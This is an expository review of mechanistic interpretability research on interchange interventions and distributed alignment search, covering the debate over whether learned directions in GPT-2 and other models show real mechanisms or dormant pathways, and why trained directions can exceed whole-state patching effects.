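The patch changes few of the model's answers. For a prompt with a logit difference of 3.5, a decrease of 46.7% leaves about 1.9, so the correct name is still more than six times as likely as the other name. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads write and read this signal, so patching a single component will rarely flip the answer, but patching three with an effect this large would. This is a fair defence of measuring the logit difference, but it also means that a researcher who looked only at interchange accuracy would probably have dismissed this direction.

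### Random weights and larger subspaces

The conclusion depends on the layer 8 MLP having no real role in the task. If it did, DAS might have found something that the earlier analysis missed. To test this, Makelov and colleagues generated an MLP with random weights and scaled its outputs to the same size as the real MLP's. They left the real MLP in place so that the model could still produce sensible text. They then trained a direction in the random MLP's activations. Patching along that direction changed the random MLP's output, and they added this change to the real MLP's output.

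Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by more than patching the original MLP direction did, although the random block is a control that has learned nothing about names. The patch is possible because the block is positioned where it receives a residual stream that already contains the order of the names and can write to the direction that the name movers read.

Another possible explanation is that the MLP does represent the order of the names, but in more than one dimension, so Makelov and colleagues also trained 100-dimensional subspaces. Patching the one in the MLP produced a decrease of 62% and flipped 13% of answers. They then split each of its 100 basis vectors into a part inside the null space and a part outside, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by these parts. The decrease fell to 17% and the share of flipped answers to 2%. The larger subspace had much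 less effect, as happens in the three-neuron network when the first two neurons are copied together. For a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, the same procedure only changed the decrease from 190% to 200%.

Overfitting does not explain the pattern either. When the training data contained only two names, DAS did overfit, scoring much better on its training prompts than on new ones. But it still found strong directions only in and near layer 8, where the signal about name order passes through.

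### A direction that passes

The direction in the residual stream held up much better. Checking it required a different definition of "disconnected", because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore used the three main name mover heads as a stand-in for all later components. These heads read the last token's state through their query matrices, which determine what each head attends to. Together the matrices respond to 192 of the 768 dimensions, so the other 576 count as disconnected for this task.

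By this definition, 91% of the trained direction's length lies in the part that the name movers read, compared with about half for a random direction. Removing the disconnected part lowers the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The disconnected part alone still has an effect of 13.9%, which makes sense because the definition ignores all the other heads.

Makelov and colleagues also estimated the direction without training a patch. They calculated how the residual state would have to change to shift the name movers' attention most strongly from one name to the other, and averaged this gradient over many prompts and the three heads. The cosine similarity between the gradient direction and the DAS direction is about 0.78. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and two random directions in this space would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. Patching along the gradient direction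 lowers the logit difference by 111.5%. This is better evidence than another high patching score, because the gradient depends only on what the name movers respond to, not on the model's final answer.

They also checked which components write to the direction on ordinary prompts. Among the attention heads and MLPs they examined, only the heads already known to produce the signal had outputs along the direction that changed with the order of the names; the layer 8 MLP's output along it did not change. So on ordinary inputs, one known group of components causes the activation along the direction to vary, and another known group reads it. This is close to what native use requires.

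The MLP direction has a larger effect than the whole MLP, but such an excess alone does not show that a patch runs through a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), and *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes most excesses of this kind to training objectives that reward a larger effect.

### Facts in GPT-2 XL

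The second experiment tested a more general ability, factual recall, in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of such facts, covering eight kinds of relation, and trained a direction in an MLP's activations at the last token of the subject. They wanted a patch from the Colosseum prompt to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They repeated this at layers throughout the model.

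The trained directions often changed the answer. Patching only the part outside the null space did not, and neither did patching the entire MLP. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the part of the direction inside the null space, as Makelov and colleagues report in the conference version, and only about 0.4 with the rest. Nearly all the variation thus came from the disconnected part, which is a cleaner instance of the pattern than the one in the name task. (They also show that such a patch has a close equivalent in a small edit to the layer's weights.)

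This experiment is weaker evidence about DAS as researchers normally use it. In the name task, one direction had to work on unseen names and sentences, but here each direction had to work only for the pair of facts it was trained on. Training had thousands of dimensions available to fit one pair, so it isn't surprising that it found a direction that worked. Still, the result shows that changing a fact by patching a layer is poor evidence that the layer stores the fact.

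### Why such directions should be common

Two tasks are too few to establish how widespread the problem is, so Makelov and colleagues add a general argument. Suppose an early component writes a concept to some direction in the residual stream, a later component reads it from there, and the MLP in between has no part in the task. That MLP will probably contain both directions that the patch needs. Researchers who trace circuits often find components arranged this way, since most circuits use only a few components spread over several layers.

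The dormant direction exists because W_out has full rank, which Makelov and colleagues confirmed for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Some pattern of neuron activity can therefore write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one that carries the concept. The MLP is not involved in the task, so on ordinary inputs that pattern should hardly vary with the concept.

The disconnected direction exists because the MLP reads the whole residual stream, which already contains the concept. The MLP's input matrix, W_in, has full rank and so preserves this information, but the non-linear function that follows could destroy it. To test this, Makelov and colleagues shifted residual states up or down along random directions and trained a classifier to tell from the neuron activations which way each state had moved. The classifier was right 87% of the time for shifts of 1% of the state's length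 and 99.6% for shifts of 10%. They also found that distances and angles between states mostly survive both the non-linear function and the projection into the null space, except in the first layer.

None of these steps depends on what the MLP has learned, which fits the result with random weights. Suitable directions therefore probably exist in most MLPs between communicating components. The argument doesn't establish how large their effect would be, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that it may be smaller than the effect of the real carrier.

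In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models to test whether training would choose them when a genuine pathway was also available. The planted pathways are inactive on all the benchmark prompts, so the models behave as before, and Liu knows exactly which patches depend on them. On a task about gender, with pathways that showed up as unusual activity in individual neurons, 81 to 100% of DAS's successful patches ran mainly through the planted pathways. DAS also continued to succeed when Liu kept it away from the genuine subspace. Because Liu planted the pathways, these percentages can't be used as an estimate for ordinary models, but they do show that DAS has no built-in preference for the mechanism the model uses.

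### Where to patch

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS at bottlenecks, where all the relevant information has to pass through, and especially in the residual stream. An MLP is not a bottleneck because the residual stream carries the signal around it, so a patch in the MLP can leave the real signal untouched and add a second one. At the last token, the residual state contains everything that earlier layers have contributed at that position, so no signal can bypass a patch there. They also recommend checking what writes to a subspace and what reads from it, rather than relying on the final output.

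Later researchers have followed this advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching experiments partly because they take place in the residual stream. Its method also chooses subspaces that share as little information with each other as possible, rather than subspaces with the largest effect. In the three-neuron network, this criterion would count against the diagonal between the first two neurons. On every input, the coordinate along that diagonal equals the coordinate along the perpendicular diagonal, (0.71, −0.71, 0), so the two share all their information.

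Patching at a bottleneck lowers the risk without removing it. The hidden layer of the three-neuron network is a bottleneck, and the diagonal patch still works there. The null-space test can also miss a misleading patch. Sutter and colleagues argue that such a patch requires only two directions that are causally unrelated in the model, not a disconnected direction and a dormant one. If both directions feed into later layers, neither lies in a null space, so removing the null-space part of the patch will not reveal that it is misleading.

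### Two signals that cancel

Makelov and colleagues consider another description of the same facts, in which the first two neurons contain two directions that carry the input, with effects of +4 and −4 that normally cancel. Patching the diagonal (0.71, 0.71, 0) in the three-neuron network raises the output from 1 to 5, while patching the perpendicular diagonal gives the state (3, −2, 1) and lowers the output to −3. On this description, the patch separates two real signals, and the MLP in GPT-2 might likewise contain real information about name order that has no net effect.

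They think this is less likely, for three reasons. Suitable directions appear even in an MLP with random weights, so they seem to follow from linear algebra rather than from anything the model learned. Strong signals that cancel almost perfectly are unlikely to be common. If the cancelling signals were real, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would take part in the task, which conflicts with the evidence that circuits use few components.

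The argument also assumes that MLPs and attention heads are the right units for an explanation. In the three-neuron network, rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal look like the true carrier and turns the other two axes into a disconnected and a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial there. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and they reject this because different components do recognisably different jobs. They concede that there is no settled definition of a true mechanistic explanation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that "illusion" is the right word in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

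## Whether such a pathway is an illusion or a discovery

In a reply published in January 2024, Wu and colleagues agree that a patch in an MLP can work through differences that later layers ignore, and they expect such cases to be common. But they object to calling this an illusion. They see these patches as "simply discoveries about distributed representations" and think a good interpretability method should be able to find them.

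"A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s 'Interpretability Illusion' Arguments" objects that the null-space test would also reject a direction that everyone accepts, and that the experiments on GPT-2 are weak. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated several of these points in their original paper.

### The accepted direction and the null-space test

In the three-neuron network, both sides treat the third neuron as the one that genuinely carries the input. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). A change to the hidden state does not affect the output if it is perpendicular to those weights, so the null space is the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 2). The third neuron's direction is not perpendicular to this plane, because it is the sum of a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2).

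Wu and colleagues patch along the remainder alone, with an input of 1 as the base and 5 as the source.

- The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so the difference is (4, 0, 4).
- Along the remainder, this difference comes to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.
- The patch adds 0.8 times the remainder, or (0, 0.32, 0.16).
- The output rises by 2 × 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.8.

The output is therefore 1.8, whereas patching the third neuron gives 5. Only 20% of the effect is left, so this direction would seem to fail the same test that the MLP direction in GPT-2 failed.

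But the result depends on how one scales the remainder. The patch formula assumes a direction of length one, and the remainder has a length of only 0.45. Scaled to length one, it is (0, 0.89, 0.45). The source and the base then differ by 1.79 along it, so the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, which restores the whole effect. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a patch along the subspace that the remainder spans, which implies this scaling. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code does rescale, but, contrary to this result, they expect rescaling to make the accepted direction look even worse.

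So both the accepted direction and the misleading diagonal between the first two neurons pass the test in its original form. This network has a single output, so the remainder of any direction that affects the output lies along (0, 2, 1), and patching along any such direction gives 5. We therefore can't use the toy network to check whether the test works. In GPT-2 Small, W_out has 768 outputs and different directions leave different remainders, so the test can distinguish between them.

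### Why natural states overlap with the null space

The reply's more general point still holds after this correction. A direction can be genuine even when most of its variation comes from a part that later layers ignore. In the example, the strength of a patch along the third neuron comes from the difference between source and base, which is 4. The null-space part of the direction contributes 3.2 of that, and the remainder contributes 0.8.

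Wu and colleagues explain this with geometry. The hidden states that inputs can produce all lie on the line along (0.71, 0, 0.71). The first layer's weights determine that line and the output weights determine the null space, so the two need not be perpendicular, and in a large network they almost never will be. A large null-space part is therefore not by itself a sign of error. This argument is correct, and it invalidates a test that measures only how much of a direction lies in the null space. But it doesn't invalidate the experiment that Makelov and colleagues ran, which removes the null-space part and checks whether the effect survives.

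The reply also argues that the toy network has two correct descriptions. A function that computes x − x + x copies its input, and either positive term can be described as doing the copying. The rotation that Makelov and colleagues used to swap the directions' roles supports this view even more strongly. In the rotated coordinates, the hidden state for input x is (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73), so the misleading diagonal, now the first coordinate, carries the input. The neuron that everyone accepted as carrying the input is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions, the same combination that produces a misleading patch.

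Wu and colleagues suggest that aligning the other hidden coordinates as well might help decide between the two descriptions, since changing the second coordinate has different effects in the two versions. But they doubt that this would leave only one correct description of a complex model.

So far, the dispute is largely about words. Calling the pathway an illusion implies that there is a true description to be mistaken about, and the toy network has no such description. Calling it a discovery is also a problem. The same kind of patch worked in an MLP with random weights, so its success shows that the block sits between two components that communicate, but hardly anything about what the block has learned.

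### What a score of 4.2% means

Wu and colleagues also object to the experimental evidence. The direction that DAS found in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 Small reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4.2%, in a model that gets about 91% of the prompts right. Wu and colleagues compare the 4.2% with the roughly 85% IIA they had seen for the price task in Alpaca, even on inputs unlike the training data, and conclude that training failed to find any relevant structure in the MLP.

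Makelov and colleagues relied mainly on the logit difference, which fell by 46.7%. Wu and colleagues object that this measure can change a great deal while behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model chooses between two names and gives the correct one a probability of 0.505. If a patch lowers that to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model still chooses the correct name.

That warning about the metric is fair, but the actual patch had a much larger effect than this. On a typical prompt, it raised the probability of the wrong name from about 3% to about 13%, considering only the two names. IIA would not detect a contribution of that size, so Makelov and colleagues preferred the logit difference for a signal that several components share.

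The reply's own experiments support them here. Wu and colleagues trained a single direction for name order at many sites in GPT-2 Small, using 200 pairs of prompts, and tested it on a sentence template that did not occur in training. At the last token, they found the following IIA:

| Site | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | 11% | 70% | 44% | 4% |
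| Attention output | 9% | 48% | 1% | 0% |
| MLP activations | 2% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| MLP output | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures agree with the original ones. Name order enters the residual stream at layer 8, mostly through attention, with little contribution from the MLPs. Scores at earlier tokens are close to zero, and a direction spread over all 16 earlier tokens in layer 7 scored only 3%. Boundless DAS, which can learn a larger subspace, scored 61% after layer 8, so there is little sign that the signal needs more than one dimension.

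Wu and colleagues then trained a direction on each attention head of layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which earlier work had identified as sources of the signal. When they trained on all the heads except one, leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered the score the most. But the two heads together reached less than 20%, and the score kept rising as they added the others. They conclude that the information is spread across heads.

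This reading is sensible, but it weakens their claim about the MLP. If 4% means that training found nothing relevant in the MLP, then 0% should mean the same for head 6. A low IIA at a single component can't show that the component plays no part. Copying the whole MLP is better evidence, because it transfers everything the block computed on the source and still doesn't move the answer in the intended direction.

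The last two rows of the table also fit the dormant-pathway account. A direction trained on the MLP's activations can use differences between inputs that lie in the null space of W_out, whereas W_out has already removed those differences from the MLP's output. However, a gap of four percentage points is too small to be strong evidence.

Wu and colleagues also object to the plots of how widely inputs spread along each part of the direction, citing work on GPT-2 XL in which neurons that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on the output. This does little to weaken Makelov and colleagues' argument, because they already claim that the null-space part correlates with the concept but doesn't affect the output, and they support that claim with patches as well as plots.

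### One direction for one pair of facts

The reply is strongest on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that the hypothesis behind each direction is then trivial. With only one pair, a patch from the Colosseum prompt succeeds if the model says "Rome", so the hypothesised algorithm just returns the answer to the source prompt. Every model that gives an answer contains something that fits this description, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions would score perfectly. DAS has trained parameters, so it needs many training examples and a separate test set, like any other machine learning method.

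This criticism does not apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and a new sentence template. Wu and colleagues also held out a template.

The two sides therefore reject the directions in both tasks, though for different reasons. In the name task, one would discard the MLP direction because its IIA is low, and the other because it fails the null-space test. The directions in the fact task do change answers, and one side rejects them because of how they were trained, while the other again relies on the null-space test. The two sides would disagree in practice only about a direction that scores well on many unseen inputs but fails the null-space test, and neither paper has one from an ordinary model. Liu describes the reply as disputing how common such patches are in practice, which is roughly right, although Wu and colleagues accept that the geometry is common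 and doubt only that anyone has shown it matters.

### States that no input produces

Wu and colleagues write in their reply that interchange interventions operate on the natural range of states "by construction". The copied values do come from natural states, but the patched state itself need not be natural, and this problem goes beyond null spaces. Even the accepted patch in the toy network gives (1, 0, 5), although no input gives the first and third neurons different values.

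In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens and when it matters. One of them, Christopher Potts, had also co-written the reply. They call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the set of states the model produces for natural inputs of the intended class.

Some divergence from the natural states is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and a patch combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that contains every patched state is a box with sides parallel to the patched axes.

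They also measured divergence in large language models for patches that add the difference between two class averages, states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to write states as sums of a few directions), and Boundless DAS on the price task. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud have to move to turn it into another. All three methods produced states further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They stress that this divergence does not make the methods invalid.

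Divergence is harmless, on their account, if it lies in the behavioural null space. For the part of the network after the patch, written ψ, and a set X of natural states, this contains every change v such that

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

A divergence can be harmless if it lies in the null space of a weight matrix, or along a coordinate where later layers depend only on the sign. A patch may give such a coordinate a value that never occurs together with the rest of the state, but nothing downstream changes as long as the sign is right. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out before the output doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it can invalidate a claim about a layer where it has not yet cancelled.

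Divergence is pernicious if it changes the output through a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural states in that context. Grant and colleagues build a small example with four inputs to a layer of three units, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. A positive total means class A. Two natural states belong to class A and two to class B:

- class A has (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
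- class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The first class A state activates only the first unit, the second activates only the second unit, and the third unit stays at zero for all four states. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either class B state changes the verdict to A, as intended. For the second class B state, the verdict changes because the first unit activates, as it does for the first class A state. For the first class B state, the verdict changes only because the third unit activates, which doesn't happen for any natural state.

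They suggest checking such a patch by moving the patched state back to the nearest point between the natural class A states. The network's classification then reverts, which they take to confirm that divergence caused the flip. But the check also rejects the patch that used an ordinary unit. Both patched states move back to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A states, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A.

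A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect during testing. In an extended version of the example, a second input supplies context. The patched network outputs A while the context value is below 0.75 and switches to a third class, C, above it. Without the patch, no context value below 1 would produce C. The patch would look perfect to a researcher who tested only values below 0.75. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and note that finding all such changes would require testing every context.

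The dormant pathways in GPT-2 are a special case of pernicious divergence, because a dormant direction hardly varies on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues also include two cancelling signals among their pernicious examples. Suppose the output weights are (1, −1, ½, ½) and the first two coordinates are always equal. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only the second coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is also −1, even though the network normally gets its answer from the last two coordinates, which the patch left unchanged. The earlier reply called x − x + x "a lovely case" of multiple abstraction. Grant and colleagues regard a patch that separates such terms as misleading evidence about the original mechanism, and consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

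### Training patches to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the DAS training objective. For each patch, they average natural states in which every variable already has the value that the patch is supposed to produce. The penalty grows as the patched state moves away from this average in distance or angle, and a weight sets how much the penalty counts relative to getting the predicted output.

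On the price task with a 7-billion-parameter model, small penalty weights reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a second experiment, a small network sorted artificial states into ten classes. Each state had two meaningful coordinates and 16 noise coordinates. In this experiment, the penalty applied only within the learned subspaces and replaced the output objective.

| Trained on | Divergence | IIA on held-out classes |
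|---|---|---|
| Predicted output | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Closeness to natural states | 0.007 | 99.88% |

The gain in IIA is tiny because there was almost no room for improvement. More usefully, the new objective also did better when trained on one cluster of classes and tested on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on the unfamiliar cluster. These runs mix three training objectives, so the correlation doesn't show that divergence itself caused the failures.

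The method is also limited in practice because it needs natural examples with the right combination of values, and some combinations may never occur in natural text. For the price task, the dataset contained so few that Grant and colleagues had to generate a text for each patch. They also concede that smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to recognise harmful divergence. Liu later used the models with planted pathways to score detectors for it.

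A direction that keeps states close to natural ones can also include neurons that don't affect the network's output. In the three-neuron network, the natural state for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5). The penalty would therefore favour the direction (0.71, 0, 0.71), which turns the base into exactly that state. This direction improves on the misleading diagonal because it keeps the dormant neuron at zero. But half of it is still the disconnected first neuron, and keeping states closer to natural ones will not remove that half.

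### Splitting a state into nearly independent parts

A different approach does not use the model's output in training. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, from August 2025, describes neighbour distance minimisation, which learns a rotation that divides the whole hidden state into several subspaces, without labels or a hypothesised algorithm. Training minimises the distance between each state and its nearest neighbour within each subspace.

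A three-dimensional example shows why this might work. Three mutually exclusive features lie in a plane, two more lie along the vertical axis, and each state is the sum of one feature from each group. If the method splits the space into the plane and the axis, the states fall on a few lines within the plane, so every state has close neighbours. If the split mixes the groups, the states spread over a whole plane and their nearest neighbours are farther away. The method starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges any two that still share too much information.

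This bears on dormant pathways because patching such a subspace copies one part of a state from another input. If the two parts of the state are truly independent, every value of one can occur with every value of the other, so the patched state is one the model could have produced on its own. This is the box-shaped case, in which, according to Grant and colleagues, patching never leaves the natural range.

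The main test used GPT-2 Small and five pieces of information that earlier circuit studies had located in the model. It patched each subspace in turn and used the Gini coefficient to measure how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few of them. A value near 1 means that one subspace has nearly all the effect, and 0 means that the effect is spread evenly. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of sparse autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. These scores come from the settings that did best on the same five tests, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

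One of the five was the order of the names after layer 8, the signal that Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues disagree about. Patching one 32-dimensional subspace changed the logit difference by 2.31, while patching the next most effective subspace, which had 96 dimensions, changed it by 0.78. The method used no information about names or answers, yet it put most of the signal in one small part of the residual stream. On ordinary text, though, nearly all states pointed the same way in that subspace, and its general meaning remained unclear.

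In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method separated knowledge the model recalls from knowledge it copies from the context. The prompts made a false claim, for example that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked for the prize again. The model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. Replacing one 256-dimensional subspace with its value from a prompt about an invented person raised this to 100%, as if the model could no longer recall the true answer. Replacing the same subspace with its value from a prompt in which only the first mention of the name had changed, which should disrupt copying from the context, did not change the share of true answers. This is good evidence that the subspace is selective, although nobody had traced the circuits involved.

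Searching for independent subspaces has limitations too. If the state consists only of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, the best split puts each in its own subspace, though the network uses neither. The method also can't separate variables that always change together, such as the first and third neurons of the toy network, even if the network uses only one of them. In the language-model experiments, the starting subspaces had at least 32 dimensions, far more than a yes-or-no variable like the order of two names should need.

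## When a learned direction does more than the whole state

Patching a trained direction often changes a model's output more than patching the entire hidden state, even though the direction is only part of that state. The direction for name order in GPT-2's residual stream was one example, and the gap can be much wider. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammar tasks, and DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

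A learned direction may have a larger effect than the whole state because it isolates the concept, while the rest of the state contains other things that work against it. This explanation favours the discovery reading. In a November 2026 study, Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that most of the extra effect comes from the training objective instead. Whole-state patching involves no training, so they use its effect at a site to measure what the network itself passes on there.

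### Why a part can exceed the whole

Suppose a researcher patches one hidden state and tracks the logit difference, here the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state. Let w be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference rises as the state moves along each coordinate. If the logit difference is close to linear over the range of the patch, copying the whole state changes it by w·Δ. A patch along a direction d of length one adds only (d·Δ)d to the base state, so its effect is

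(w·d)(d·Δ)

Now take as many perpendicular directions as the state has dimensions. The patches along them add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole state:

(w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + (w·d₂)(d₂·Δ) + … = w·Δ

A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the remaining directions sum to a negative number, meaning that together they move the output back towards the base's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz give computer-checked proofs of the same result for larger subspaces and for averages over many pairs of inputs. These results all hold to first order, meaning that they ignore any curvature in how the output responds.

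A negative remainder can arise without a competing feature, as it does in their two-dimensional example. The two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0). The output responds equally to both coordinates, so w = (1, 1).

| Part copied from the source | Change to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of the variable, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between Δ and w, (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 |
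| Perpendicular to the halfway direction, (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction does better than the variable's own direction because it also moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the two inputs do not differ. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it moves the state 0.35 the opposite way along that coordinate.

If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the one coordinate where the inputs differ, so copying the whole state has no effect. The direction halfway between Δ and w is now (0.71, 0.71). Patching along it adds (0.5, 0.5) to the state and changes the output by 0.5. This direction mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one, as Makelov and colleagues described, so the dormant pathway is the extreme case of a more general effect.

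For a single pair of inputs, the direction with the largest effect always lies halfway between Δ and w. If all pairs in a task share the same gradient direction, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle θ between that direction and the average change of the state:

largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

Patching the best single direction has 1.2 times the effect of patching the whole state when the average change and the gradient are 45 degrees apart, 1.5 times at 60 degrees, 3.4 at 80 and 6.2 at 85. Patching along either the average change or the gradient alone has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. Only a direction that combines the two can have a larger effect.

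### What the training objective rewards

Whether training finds such a combination depends on the objective. In CausalGym, DAS minimises cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched model gives to the source's answer. Suppose the source input is a negative film review, and the unpatched model gives "terrible" a probability of 70% on it. A patch that reproduces this behaviour has a loss of 0.36. A patch that raises the probability to 95% has a loss of 0.05, so training favours it, even though the unpatched model is less confident in that answer.

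Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, trained DAS on the logit difference, which has no upper limit. To first order, such an objective selects the direction with the largest effect that the network and inputs allow. A difference of means or a probe is fitted using only the states and their labels, so the fitting does not select for a larger effect on the output.

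An objective can also aim for an effect of a particular size. Tanyel and Ayvaz tried the squared error between a patch's effect and the total effect, which is how much the logit difference changes when the source input replaces the base input entirely. This penalises effects that are too large as well as those that are too small.

Bao and colleagues (2026) had already proposed a different correction, a variant of DAS called CDAS. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, CDAS keeps the patch formula and changes only the objective. It minimises the difference, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, between the patched model's next-token predictions and the model's ordinary predictions on the source input. In the film example, the loss is zero if the patched model reproduces the source's predictions, including the 70% for "terrible", and rises if the patch pushes that figure to 95%. Bao and colleagues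 argue that objectives that maximise a probability are prone to overfitting, and call their own objective "a weaker but more faithful supervision signal".

### Results at the last state

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on 90 tasks from six published sources, covering grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and people, and indirect objects. They used fourteen models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model and task, they trained single directions under every objective from the same three random starting points and measured the effects on separate test pairs. They kept the 1,168 model-task combinations that had enough test pairs and in which changing the input clearly changed the answer.

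They started with the last state before the output, at the last token. Everything that affects the answer passes through this state, so copying the whole state reproduces the total effect exactly, and there is no doubt about what the network produces there.

When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, and its median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When trained with squared error from the same starting points, the directions had effects that differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. CDAS was also close overall, with medians between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total effect, but individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times. Because only the objective differed, this is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess.

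Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested several other explanations.

- Unfinished training does not explain the excess, because ten passes through the data gave much the same result as one.
- A competing feature would be a natural suspect in CausalGym's tasks on subject–verb agreement, where the two sentences often have different nouns as well as different numbers ("senators" against "minister"). On new pairs that differed only in number, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases, by about as much as before. These pairs cannot separate number from other properties of the plural form.
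- Overfitting to particular sentences or names fails too. On the name task with two names, DAS exceeded the total effect in all 13 models tested on sentence templates held out from training. An excess that all sentences share survives this kind of test.

The effect was smaller on less similar data. When sentiment directions trained on film reviews were tested on other kinds of text, the median fell to 0.83 times the total effect. On differently constructed grammar tests, it fell to 0.45. But in many of these cases, no single direction reliably exceeded the total effect any more, so the tests had little chance of showing an excess.

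The 65 cases without an excess also fit the theory fairly well. In 37 of them, the search found no direction that reliably exceeded the total effect. Most of these come from a version of the name task with twenty names, where different pairs of names need different directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained 16-dimensional subspaces there, DAS exceeded the total effect in every case. Another 27 are grammar tasks in which the base's answer had a probability of less than 1%. Lowering that answer's logit further would have increased the logit difference but would have had almost no effect on the cross-entropy loss.

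The theory also predicts how much the effect of a single direction can exceed that of the whole state. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in the state and the gradient was 79.7 degrees. This angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect of a single direction with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2, because it compresses its final logits with a non-linear function that makes the first-order estimate less accurate.

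In larger models, a learned direction could exceed the effect of the whole state by more. From the smallest to the largest of three models in each of the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the largest possible effect grew by a median of 24 to 41%, and the effect of DAS grew by 16 to 29%. The largest models in two of these families also differ from the smaller ones in design, so size may not be the only cause.

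### Results inside the network

Earlier in the network, several token positions carry information about the answer. Copying the whole state at one position therefore usually produces only part of the total effect, and one has to measure how much. Copying states can also produce more than the total effect. In Pythia-410m, copying the states of the adjective and the verb in a film review changed the output by about 120% of the total effect. The total effect is a poor reference inside the network because these interventions mix base and source states, so Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each direction with the whole state at the same location.

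They did this in the six smallest models, with up to a billion parameters, at every second layer and at the last token of each part of the sentence. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations that the change of input could reach. The median excess at these locations was 14% of the total effect. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results on three grammar tasks, with an excess at 1,322 of 1,352 locations.

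In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source prompt has negative words in place of "sweet" and "cherished". Copying the whole state from the source at "cherished" in layer 10 changes the answer by 9% of the total effect, while copying only the DAS direction changes it by 86%. A researcher who saw only the 86% figure might conclude that the model relies heavily on this word at this layer.

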